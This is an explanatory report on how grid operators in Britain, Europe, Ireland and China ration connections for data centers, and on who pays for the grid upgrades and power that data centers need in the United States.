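| Order of application | Germany | Speculative data center |
| Readiness | Great Britain | Ordinary data center |
| Strategic importance | Great Britain's AI Growth Zones | AI data center in the selected zone |
| Social priority | Netherlands | Housing district with a hospital |
| Largest carbon reduction | Spain | Steelworks |
| Conditions of entry | Ireland | Ordinary data center, if it brings 100 MW of generation or storage |
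| Cap on data centers | Belgium (a possibility) | Steelworks, if data centers have used up their quota |

(The table simplifies the rules. Some cover only certain kinds of applicant, and an operator may divide capacity among several projects.)

### Readiness: how Britain reordered its queue

By 2025, developers in Great Britain had more than 700 GW of power plants and storage waiting in a first-come, first-served queue, about four times what the country needs for its 2030 clean power target. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) reviewed around 3,000 applications and reordered the whole queue. To keep a firm place, a developer had to show the project was ready, for example with land rights or planning permission. Power plants and storage also had to fit within the amount of each technology the government wants in each region by 2030 and 2035.

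In December 2025, NESO (2025) gave 283 GW of generation and storage a place in the new queue and left out more than 300 GW. The reform removed 153 GW of battery projects, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2025). Their developers can reapply later.

Few data centers lost their place in the queue. The transmission queue held 96 GW of demand when it closed to new applications in June 2025, and NESO kept 99 GW of it in December. (The small increase probably comes from different counting methods.) One reason is that demand projects had to be only "ready", not "needed", as techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* points out. The tests may not explain the whole difference, though. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for contractors, finds that most of the capacity without a fixed date belonged to developers who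 had opted out of a firm offer.

Britain therefore still has far more data centers in its queue than it could use. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, counts about 73 GW in some 315 projects, while national peak demand is 45 GW and existing data centers total about 2 GW. Stricter evidence requirements would shorten the queue, but not enough. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*, a law firm's commentary, cites NESO's finding that 71 data centers, totaling about 20 GW, had both a financial commitment and a final investment decision. Even those would provide more than three times the 6 GW of AI capacity that the government thinks it needs by 2030.

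### A deposit large enough to matter

In July 2026, Ofgem proposed two further tests for data center projects, including those already in the queue. One is a commitment fee for sites above 40 MW. The developer would have to provide security for the full fee from the day it accepts a connection offer until the site receives power. It would get the money back if the project went ahead as planned, and lose it if the project ended early or broke the rules.

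The proposed fee is 2.5–7.5% of the average cost of a data center, or about GBP 237,500–712,500 per megawatt. That is GBP 47.5–142.5 million for a 200 MW site. The Southwest Power Pool asks for at most USD 335,000 for a site of the same size.

A fee of this kind costs a speculator much more than a serious developer, because the speculator is more likely to lose it. Suppose a project has a probability $p$ of success, which brings a gain $G$, and otherwise forfeits the fee $F$. Staying in the queue pays only if

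$$p\,G > (1-p)\,F$$

A speculator with a 10% chance of success needs a gain of at least nine times the fee, or GBP 2.1–6.4 million per megawatt. The whole data center costs only about GBP 9.5 million per megawatt, so few speculators could expect that much. A developer with an 80% chance needs a quarter of the fee, or GBP 59,000–178,000 per megawatt. (This leaves out the cost of providing the security, which a large cloud company can bear more easily than a small developer.)

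The other proposal is a series of milestones at which the developer would have to show that it has a credible customer for the computing, has ordered the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive, and has the necessary money and technical ability. A project that missed a milestone could lose its place.

The customer test could remove many projects. The research group Science Works found that more than two-fifths of Britain's proposed data center capacity had no announced tenant (reported in Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Some of those developers may have tenants they have not named. Others may be unable to sign one yet, because tenants have good reason to wait until they know when the power will arrive. Ofgem proposes separate requirements for companies that will run their own data centers and for those that will lease or sell them,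 which could help if the timing is right. It planned to decide on both proposals later in 2026.

### Strategic importance: AI Growth Zones

Britain has more ready projects than its grid can take, so it also needs a way to choose among them. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centers of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026).

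Until now, NESO and the network companies have been unable to move a particular data center or factory up the queue. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) proposes three ways to do this for the zones and other projects on a published list. When a project leaves the queue, its capacity could go to a strategic project instead of the next in line. NESO could also reserve a connection point and a place in the queue before the capacity is needed. Strategic projects would also get priority when NESO processes each new batch of applications, probably twice a year.

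If a 200 MW project drops out, for example, a growth zone could receive its capacity even though another data center had been ready and waiting for longer. That data center would be no worse off than before the withdrawal, but it would not benefit from the freed capacity. The project passed over could also be a factory, unless the government had put the factory on the list too.

Reserving capacity also carries a risk, because a connection held for a zone with no customer is as unavailable to others as one held by a phantom project. This could happen in Britain, where only 13% of planned data center capacity was under construction in October 2026, and Koopman quotes an analyst who says demand for British computing might be low. But Microsoft dropped plans for a large AI data center in Essex after delays in securing power, so the queue explains at least some of the weak construction figures.

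The latest official position, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), came with the October 2026 budget. It sets out tests that a strategic data center must meet to qualify for extra help. Developers must cover the energy costs they create, agree a plan for investment in the local community, create jobs, and report their energy and water use every year. New sites should use no more than 1.3 MW in total for each megawatt of computing equipment. "Exceptionally strategic" sites may also generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection.

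These tests have little to do with whether the grid can serve a project. Projects must meet them to win political support as local opposition grows. Several also require subjective judgments, such as how much local investment is enough. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers think this uncertainty could complicate investment decisions.

The government may later go further and match all data center connections to regional targets, which would in effect apply to data centers the "needed" test that power plants already face. It is also considering whether to require very large customers to provide a minimum level of flexibility.

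### Social priority in the Netherlands

The Dutch regulator, ACM, starts from what society needs most. As the IEA described it in February 2026, ACM was working on a framework with three groups of projects that would go ahead of everyone else:

1. "Congestion softeners", which free capacity for other customers
2. Security, including hospitals and police stations
3. Basic needs, such as housing, schools and public transport

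An ordinary data center fits none of these groups, however ready it is and however early it applied. It has to wait until the priority projects have the grid capacity they need, and new priority projects can keep joining the queue ahead of it. Hospitals and schools use little power by comparison, but housing can use a lot, particularly where heat pumps replace gas boilers.

A data center could try to qualify as a congestion softener. Suppose a 20 MW site installs a 30 MW battery in an area where the grid is full for three hours each evening. If the battery stores at least 90 MWh and can recharge at night, it could supply the data center during those hours and send 10 MW to the neighbors. The area would then have more capacity at the peak than before the data center arrived. It is uncertain whether ACM would accept such a site, and the grid operator would need a guarantee that the battery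 is available every evening. A developer that cannot offer this may have to accept one of the interruptible Dutch contracts.

The Dutch order is easy to defend to the public, and it protects customers who could never outbid a technology company. But it treats everyone in the last group the same, so a data center that hosts a hospital's records and one that generates advertising images would both wait behind a new tram line.

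### Spain ranks projects by carbon

Spain has introduced a tender for 3.7 GW of grid capacity for large loads. The IEA lists it among grid auctions, but says Spain prioritizes the projects with the biggest carbon reduction, so the highest bid does not decide the result.

This puts data centers at a disadvantage. Electric boilers drawing 100 MW all year produce about 876,000 MWh of heat. Burning gas for the same heat emits roughly 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a factory that switches to electric boilers avoids about 175,000 tonnes a year, minus the emissions from generating its electricity. A new data center usually adds demand without replacing any fuel. It could claim a reduction if its waste heat replaced gas in nearby buildings, but few sites have enough buildings close by.

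The ranking also depends on how the government measures the reduction in emissions. Suppose a 300 MW steelworks would avoid 300,000 tonnes a year, and a 50 MW chemical plant 100,000 tonnes. The steelworks ranks higher by total reduction, but the chemical plant ranks higher if the government divides by the capacity each project uses, at 2,000 tonnes per megawatt against 1,000. The second method makes more sense where the grid is the scarce resource.

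A price auction would probably favor data centers, since a company can afford to bid high for a connection if its expensive chips would otherwise sit idle. Romania already auctions ten-year connections, but only to renewable power plants and storage. The British government has asked for views on auctioning capacity to strategic customers. The case for a price auction is that it makes companies reveal how much they value a connection, which no application form can do reliably, and that it would raise money that could pay for new lines. The objection is that connecting a hospital or a bus depot may be worth more to the public than its operator can pay.

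### Ireland makes data centers bring their own supply

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, a far larger share than in most countries. EirGrid, the transmission operator, has restricted new connections around Dublin since 2021. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to connect a data center only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said it did not want a moratorium, but its criteria were strict enough to have the effect of one, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry.

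A new policy replaced that direction in December 2025. It applies to all new data center applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) reports that the main conditions cover applications to import more than 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW).

Such a site must provide generation or storage capacity equal to its maximum import, on its own land or nearby. This capacity must be dispatchable, meaning its owner can turn it on when needed, and must take part in the electricity market. The developer must also obtain at least 80% of the site's annual demand from new renewable power plants in Ireland. Grid companies also consider the site's location.

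For a data center that draws 100 MW all year, the developer needs 100 MW of generation or storage and 700,800 MWh of renewable electricity a year. Supplying that electricity takes about 267 MW of wind turbines if Irish wind farms produce on average 30% of their maximum output. The data center therefore requires nearly 370 MW of other equipment, which also needs land, permits and in most cases a grid connection.

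In *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, O'Neill and Loughrey call this a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. Developers who had no way to connect now have one, if they can finance a power plant. Smaller companies that cannot finance one lose out, or may try to stay below the threshold, as some New York developers do by splitting their projects.

The rule protects the electricity supply better than the climate. Wind farms can match 80% of a data center's consumption over a year and still produce almost nothing in a calm week, when the site's own plant may have to run on gas. Opponents have challenged the policy in the High Court on climate grounds. In November 2026 the regulator's lawyers denied that the regulator had breached climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that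 it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

Gas supply is also becoming a bottleneck. The regulator's analysis, reported in The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026), found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large gas power stations, or 2.6 million homes. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas during extreme cold, and data centers are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. But the electricity grid is also most likely to need the data centers' power plants on cold evenings, and a plant without gas can't help unless it keeps another fuel on site.

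Even with these conditions, the data centers already contracted are enough to keep demand growing. CRU figures show their use rising from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard a projection of about 35% by 2035.

### Caps, and what the EU leaves to its members

The IEA reported in February 2026 that Elia, which runs Belgium's transmission grid, might limit the total capacity it allocates to data centers, in line with its plans for building new grid. The aim would be to keep some capacity free for other industrial customers. In Canada, Alberta's grid operator already limits how much large load can connect, based on what the system can reliably serve.

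A cap limits how much grid capacity data centers get as a group but doesn't determine which of them get it. If Elia set aside 500 MW and filled it in order of application, 300 MW of phantom projects would leave only 200 MW for real ones. A cap therefore protects factories and other industries from phantom data center requests, but it makes the problem worse for real data centers unless the operator adds a readiness test or a large deposit. A cap could also leave capacity unused if the expected factories are never built.

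EU law does not impose one order of priority on these countries. The European Grids Package of December 2025 included guidance on connections that encourages regulators to offer flexible contracts where the grid is full. German operators still mostly follow the order of application, though 50Hertz, one of the country's four transmission grid operators, has called for a new procedure. A data center developer in the EU therefore faces a carbon ranking in one country, a power plant requirement in another and a first-come, first-served queue in a third. Companies that can choose their location may go where the rules suit them. In Ireland, the industry already complains that connection delays deter developers from investing, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026).

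### Planning grid and demand together in China

China focuses less on ranking applicants than on preparing the grid for them. A government notice on renewable energy calls for planners to coordinate the construction of power plants and networks, and for grid companies to share more data. The IEA lists the notice among the frameworks that cover large loads. China also has a "green channel" that speeds up planning and construction of lines of 500 kilovolts and above for large groups of renewable power plants.

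If planners know where a data center will go, they can start work on the line before its developer applies for a connection. This works best where the state controls the grid companies and can secure land and permits quickly, which helps explain why China builds extra-high-voltage lines much faster than Europe. The developer gives up some choice of site, and the state risks building in the wrong place. Rising curtailment of wind and solar power in China suggests that the state's coordination is far from perfect.

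### Have any of these rules shortened the wait?

The clearest reported result is from China, where a policy that the IEA calls "Three Provinces" cut connection times for large loads by more than 40%. (The Chinese word for "province" also means "to save", and the name probably refers to saving time, effort and money.) The figure covers large loads in general, though, and data centers may be harder to connect than the average factory.

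The British government expects its AI Growth Zones to get power up to five years sooner, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*, but this is only a forecast. The zones would gain some of that time by receiving reserved or reallocated capacity that would otherwise have gone to other customers. Developers could save time without delaying anyone by building high-voltage lines and substations themselves, which the government also wants to allow.

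The evidence on Britain's wider reform is less encouraging. NESO had promised a protected connection date to 340 projects that were among the most advanced in the queue. In February 2026, Ofgem reported that 210 of them, or 62%, would get a different date or connection point. A new connection point does not necessarily mean a delay, but Anthony at GridteamAI reports that the first promised dates have slipped. The UK government says that not all demand projects will connect sooner, because the benefit depends heavily on location and the grid still takes a long time to build.

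The Dutch, Spanish and Irish rules are too recent to test in the same way. The Irish rule may lengthen the wait for an individual data center at first, because its developer now also has to finish a power plant or a large battery.

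## Who pays for the grid that data centers need?

A data center normally pays for the equipment that serves only its own site. It and the utility's other customers share the cost of new power plants and of upgrades deeper in the grid. Most of the dispute is about these shared costs.

| Cost | Example | How it usually reaches bills |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | A substation at the site and a short line to it | The developer pays for the construction |
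| Deeper grid upgrades | A stronger transmission line 50 miles away | All grid users pay through transmission charges |
| Generation | New power plants, or higher prices for power from existing ones | Customers pay through regulated rates or wholesale prices |

In *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), published on the Energy Institute Blog, University of California, Berkeley economist Severin Borenstein explains why grid operators usually spread the second cost across customers. A new substation may later serve other customers, and spare capacity on a line becomes more valuable as demand grows. Charging everything to the data center is simple only if nobody else will ever use that part of the grid.

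The third cost is the hardest to assign. Suppose existing customers buy 100 TWh a year on a wholesale market, and a group of data centers raises the average price from USD 40 to USD 42 per megawatt-hour. The data centers pay USD 42 for all their power, so they pay their own way in the usual sense. But existing customers pay USD 200 million a year more, and the money goes to power plant owners. Borenstein points out that other markets don't make new buyers compensate existing ones for this. For example, companies that export natural gas aren't expected to refund American households when gas prices rise.

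### How the same data center can lower or raise rates

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of USD 500 million a year for its grid and power plants, and sells 10 TWh. Fixed costs then add 5 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A data center asks for about 230 MW, which is 2 TWh a year, and the utility spends another USD 60 million a year to serve it. If all customers pay the same average rate, the outcome depends on what the data center does next:

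| | Fixed costs (USD million a year) | Sales (TWh) | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 500 | 10 | 5.0 |
| It arrives as planned | 560 | 12 | 4.7 |
| It uses 40% of what it asked for | 560 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| It never arrives | 560 | 10 | 5.6 |
| It arrives, but the upgrades cost USD 150 million a year | 650 | 12 | 5.4 |

The break-even point is USD 100 million a year, the amount the data center contributes at the old rate. If the data center arrives three years late, the other customers pay an extra 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in each of those years, the same as if it had never come.

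Customers can also miss out on the savings when everything goes well. Burgess (2026) warns in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine new costs with old, lower sales figures when they ask for a rate. In the example, dividing USD 560 million by the old 10 TWh gives 5.6 cents per kWh. The utility would then sell 12 TWh at that rate and collect USD 672 million, USD 112 million more than its costs.

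In a follow-up to its 2025 study of energy and AI, the IEA concluded that data centers do not necessarily raise electricity prices. Where a system has spare power, steady new demand spreads the cost of plants and lines over more electricity, which can lower the average price. Where supply is tight, new demand requires investment and can push prices up. The IEA also warns that data centers often request larger connections than they need at first and increase their use gradually, which is the 40% case in the table.

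### What past bills show

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) provide the best evidence that data centers have lowered rates. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, they estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential rate by about 0.4%. By that estimate, data center growth from 2019 to 2024 would have left the average American household's rate 6% lower than it would otherwise have been.

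A simple comparison of states would not show this reliably, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore looked only at the data center growth they could predict from the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. They assumed that, after adjusting for population and the size of the economy, those plans affect today's electricity rates only through data centers. That assumption is debatable, since highways also attracted factories and warehouses, which use the grid too. The statistical link between highways and data centers is also fairly weak, although a test designed for weak links still ruled out an increase in rates. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and utilities gain from growing demand.

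Other studies found little effect in either direction. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University estimated that bills rose by USD 1.84 a month after accounting for income, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. It found some sign of higher bills four to five years after a data center opened, but the pattern was unclear for whole utilities, the level at which regulators set rates. In a study for Virginia's legislature, the consulting company E3 found no evidence that data centers had shifted costs to households.

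Figures from Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, are less reassuring. Its cost study for 2024, cited in the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), compared how much each group of customers paid above the cost of serving it, as a return on the equipment it used. Large, steady users, mainly data centers, provided a return of 6.3% overall and 3.0% on transmission. Only outdoor lighting provided less. This does not prove that households subsidized data centers, because the result depends on how Dominion divides shared costs among its customers. But the commission was concerned enough to order the company to develop other ways of dividing them.

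### Why the next few years could be worse

Watten and colleagues use data through 2024 and caution that limits on supply could reverse the effect. In their model, new demand lowers average prices only if nothing prevents companies from building new capacity. Connection queues for power plants are such an obstacle, so a slow queue can raise household bills as well as delay developers.

This seems to have happened in PJM's capacity auctions, which set the price that electricity suppliers pay for their share of peak demand in a future year. The price rose from USD 28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to USD 269.92 for 2025/26 and USD 325 for 2028/29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Price caps prevented larger increases in the last three auctions.

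A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of the peak would pay less than USD 3 a month at an auction price of USD 28.92 and about USD 30 a month at USD 325. Many households will not pay the full difference, because suppliers that own power plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price (PJM, 2026). Data centers are not the only cause of the increase. E3 also points to changes in supply, including a rule that gave fossil-fuel plants less credit for their reliability.

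PJM's market monitor attributed USD 6.3 billion of the latest auction's USD 16.4 billion cost to data centers, and USD 29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions combined (Utility Dive). In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed USD 6.5 billion to data centers, of which about USD 6.2 billion was for data centers that did not exist yet, according to another Utility Dive article. If PJM's forecast includes projects that are never built, customers will therefore pay for them anyway. Data centers made up a smaller share of total wholesale costs, 9% in the first part of 2026, because that total also includes energy and transmission (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

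Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled Texas in 2030 if developers built all 371 data centers they had announced, a total of 38.9 GW. In the main case, residential electricity costs for May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about USD 16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and new transmission the other 32%.

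Several of their other results help show what would protect households:

- Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers reduced the increase to 0.92 cents, mostly through lower wholesale prices.
- Leaving data centers out when dividing up transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. Texas charges for transmission according to use at the summer peaks, so something similar could happen if data centers switched to their own generators at those hours.
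- A quarter of the announced data centers was enough to cause 60% of the wholesale price effect. Households would therefore not escape most of it if many of the projects turned out to be phantoms.

The 1.64-cent forecast assumes extreme growth, equal to nearly half of the Texas grid's record demand. It does not contradict the 6% fall that Watten and colleagues found for a period when data centers were much smaller and the grid had more spare capacity.

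### Deposits, upfront payments and minimum bills

Utilities use several contract terms to make sure that a data center pays for the grid equipment they build for it. The simplest is a deposit. According to the IEA, ComEd in Illinois charges a refundable deposit of USD 1 million for data center requests of 50 MW or more. That is USD 20,000 per megawatt for a 50 MW site but only USD 2,000 per megawatt for a 500 MW one. Because the deposit is refundable, it costs the developer only the interest, perhaps USD 70,000 a year. A deposit of this size can deter phantom projects, but if a real project failed, it would cover very little of the cost of the grid built for it.

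Upfront payment protects other customers better, because the developer has already paid for the grid work if the data center never opens. Under Pacific Gas and Electric's Electric Rule 30 in California, applicants who agree to pay in advance for the transmission work they need can cut the connection timeline from 18–22 months to around 2–5 months. The time saved probably comes from faster approval, since paying early wouldn't get a large transformer delivered in five months. The rule also suits most big technology firms, which have plenty of cash and are in a hurry.

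Under minimum payment terms, a customer pays for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it. A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee covering the remaining minimum payments. AEP Ohio requires a 12-year contract with an 85% minimum, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). Ameren Missouri also requires at least 12 years, plus up to five more while the site grows to full size. The American Public Power Association, summarizing a review of 55 sets of terms for large loads, reports that the median minimum contract length has risen from 5 years to 12 for terms proposed since 2025.

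The review found size thresholds from 0.3 to 150 MW. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists one remedy for developers splitting projects to stay below a threshold, a clause that adds up the demand of all the sites a company and its affiliates own.

### Dominion's terms, with numbers

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so Dominion's terms for large users matter more than most. The company proposed that these users commit for 14 years to pay for at least 85% of their contracted network capacity and 60% of their contracted generation capacity. The Virginia State Corporation Commission approved the terms in November 2025, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply to customers of at least 25 MW whose average demand is at least 75% of their peak.

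Take a site with a contract for 100 MW. Suppose network capacity costs USD 72,000 per megawatt each year and generation capacity USD 120,000. (These prices are invented, and fuel is extra.)

| Actual use (MW) | Pays for network (MW) | Pays for generation (MW) | Yearly charge (USD million) | Charge without minimums (USD million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
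| 40 | 85 | 60 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 85 | 60 | 13.3 | 0 |

At 40 MW, the data center uses 40% of its capacity but pays 69% of the full charge. The USD 5.9 million it doesn't pay is mostly for generation. Dominion can recover some of that because it buys part of its power on the market and can buy less when a customer uses less. It can't recover the cost of an underused substation this way, which explains why the minimum charge is higher for the network than for generation.

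A data center that closes after five years owes the minimum charges for the other nine, or about USD 120 million in the example. Dominion also holds collateral of USD 1.5 million per megawatt, which falls by a fourteenth each year. After five years, USD 96 million of the original USD 150 million would remain. But customers with strong credit can reduce the requirement by up to 70%, which would leave as little as USD 29 million. If such a company went bankrupt, Dominion might not collect the rest of the exit fee.

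E3 modeled a 100 MW data center under these terms and found that it would pay more than the cost of serving it in most scenarios (E3). The terms also appear to make developers more careful about how much capacity they request, since they pay for every unused megawatt for 14 years.

Consumer advocates think the decision protects households too little, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. The same order raised the typical household's monthly bill by about USD 11 in 2026, before the new terms take effect. But the commission left some of Dominion's forecast spending on data centers out of the new rates, accepting a lower forecast based on customers who had signed service agreements or had signed or pending construction authorizations.

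### What Dominion's other customers could still pay for

Dominion's terms remove most of the risk that a data center arrives late, uses little power or closes within a few years, but they are weaker in four other situations.

**The data center leaves when the contract ends.** If the data center stays beyond its 14-year contract, the minimum charges continue. If it leaves then, it owes no exit fee, although the grid built for it may last much longer. A USD 100 million line written off evenly over 40 years would still have USD 65 million to recover after 14 years. Other customers would pay that, plus the return on the investment, unless someone else used the line. The 14 years include up to four for the site to reach full size, so the data center may pay the full minimum charges for only ten.

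**The data center needs less capacity.** With three years' notice, a customer can give up 20% of its capacity for free, and another 30% if someone else takes it over. After the 20% cut, the minimums on a 100 MW contract would fall to 68 MW of network and 48 MW of generation.

The 14-year term, exit fee and collateral apply only to new customers who sign on or after January 1, 2027. This gives developers a reason to sign earlier and leaves many of Virginia's existing data centers outside the strictest terms.

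**Data center demand raises wholesale prices.** The minimum generation charge excludes what Dominion pays for capacity through PJM. Even if it included that cost, a contract with one utility could not compensate customers elsewhere in PJM's area who pay a higher auction price.

The commission also did not decide how the exit fees Dominion collects would be used. Households would benefit only if the fees were later used to lower rates.

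### State and federal proposals in December 2026

Virginia's commission went further on transmission in 2026, ordering Dominion to develop a policy that assigns the cost of transmission equipment directly to the data centers and other large users that connect to it (News From The States). The data center industry's trade group did not object. Its Virginia director expects large users to pay a growing share of transmission costs, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Direct assignment works well for a line that serves one site but is harder when the line also makes the grid more reliable for a nearby town, because someone has to decide how much the town should pay.

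The US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026. The bill is based on the principle that electricity users of 100 MW or more should pay for the infrastructure upgrades they require, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank (*Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing, and did not expect the Senate to pass it before the November elections (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). The Senate had apparently still not passed it by early December. If the Senate does not act before the new Congress meets in January, the House will have to start again.

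The White House has relied on its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which says that data centers should cover all the costs they impose. Seven large technology companies signed it in March 2026. Borenstein could find no details about it beyond a press release. FERC has also not settled who pays. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM does not address who pays for upgrades deeper in the grid (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

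The bill and Virginia's orders mainly concern infrastructure costs, but evidence from PJM and the Texas model suggests that wholesale prices are the larger threat to household bills. Requiring data centers to bring new power plants, as Ireland does, would address wholesale prices more directly because it adds supply along with demand. Borenstein considers the idea promising but complicated.

A quicker option is to change the auction. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor urged PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Removing data centers would lower the price for everyone else, but PJM would then have bought no capacity for the data centers that do open.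 They would need their own supply or have to accept cuts when power is short.

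## What do developers do when the grid connection comes too late?

Grid constraints could delay about one-fifth of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030. The IEA first published this estimate in *Energy and AI* (2025) and repeated it in *Electricity 2026* without explaining the calculation.

For the original estimate, the IEA looked at where data centers are planned, along with local congestion, grid policies and connection times. It then developed several scenarios for how much capacity might connect late. The accompanying chart, *Global data centre capacity additions in the Base Case* (2025), compares the delayed capacity with all additions from 2025 to 2030 in the agency's central forecast. The IEA does not offer the chart's data for download, so outsiders cannot easily check which regions contribute most to the result.

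The one-fifth figure also doesn't account for the length of the delays, so a data center that opens six months late apparently counts the same as one that opens five years late. The IEA expects data center infrastructure to grow by more than 100 GW by 2030, so at least 20 GW would be at risk of delay.

The executive summary of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) does not update the one-fifth estimate, which dates from April 2025, before most of the growth in the Texas queue. The IEA now finds that bottlenecks have worsened, with waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places. The estimate is therefore best treated as rough.

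### Five ways to respond

| Choice | Time to power | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full connection | Often 5–10 years where the grid is full | Lost income | The connection date slips again |
| Start with part of the power | As soon as the first part is available | Little extra equipment | The rest arrives late |
| Move to another site | 1–3 years to build, plus a new connection process | New land and studies | The new grid fills up too |
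| Use on-site power as a bridge | Perhaps 1–2 years with turbines in hand, 5 or more without | Usually above the grid price | The turbines arrive no sooner than the grid |
| Stay off the grid for good | The same as for a bridge | The same, for the life of the site | A gas failure stops the whole site |

Waiting is expensive for a developer who has already built. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at USD 40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, or USD 40–50 billion for 1 GW. At a 7% cost of capital, a finished but idle 1 GW site would cost USD 2.8–3.5 billion a year. Its chips would also be aging. Computing equipment can become obsolete four to six years after installation, while a transformer typically lasts 30 years (IEA, 2025). Developers can avoid most of this loss by delaying the chips and later buildings until they have a firm connection date.

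**Phased energization** means connecting part of a site first and adding power later. If a developer wants 200 MW but the local substation has only 80 MW to spare, the first buildings can open on 80 MW while the utility installs a transformer for the rest. This suits data centers because operators fill them with servers gradually. Even finished sites rarely use all the capacity they reserved. EPRI found that the large cloud companies' sites it examined used on average 75% of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared facilities used 57%. The main risk for the developer is having to operate for years on 80 MW with land, cooling and financing sized for 200 MW.

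**Moving** is easiest for companies that train AI models, since no user is waiting for an immediate answer. But they have not moved far. The IEA studied 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, each designed for 600 MW to 5 GW, and found that 19 were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

Worldwide, about 65% of the data center capacity under construction is in existing clusters, which the IEA defines as areas with at least 500 MW of data centers within 100 km. The share is nearly 55% for announced projects, and more of the remainder would form new clusters. In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all new capacity is going into existing clusters, while Texas is gaining new ones around Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. Some developers may be choosing these places to avoid a full grid, but cheap land and power also attract them, and the motives can't be distinguished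 from location data.

A region with spare capacity may not keep it for long. After Alberta's government set out to attract data centers, developers requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator then set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW, enough for less than 8% of the requests.

### How much on-site power is there?

Behind-the-meter supply is on-site generation or storage on the customer's side of the grid meter. The largest data center to have used it as its main source of power is in Tennessee (the details match xAI's Colossus site in Memphis). Its owner installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of backup batteries became available.

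Many developers have announced larger projects, almost all in the United States and mostly gas-fueled. The IEA, using data from Global Energy Monitor, counts 5.6 GW under construction, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed, for a total of about 97 GW. That is roughly half of the 189 GW that Global Energy Monitor counted by mid-2026. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by an IEA analyst (Kauf, 2026), gives a smaller US pipeline of 47 GW, probably because it covers only some of these projects.

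Satellite images provide a better measure of progress. The IEA was able to track 63 of the planned plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | 5% |

Rounding makes the columns add up to slightly more than 100%. Work began on roughly 7 GW in a year, while the completed share did not grow. At that pace, it would take about five more years just to start the rest. According to the IEA press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, many projects are at an early stage because of technical and financial hurdles.

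The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030. Because these sites need spare units, the plants would support only about 9–20 GW of data center demand. That is similar to the 20 GW or more at risk from grid delays. However, on-site gas would not offset the delays, because it is concentrated in one country and some of its users would have received a grid connection on time.

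### Turbines, engines, fuel cells, batteries and solar

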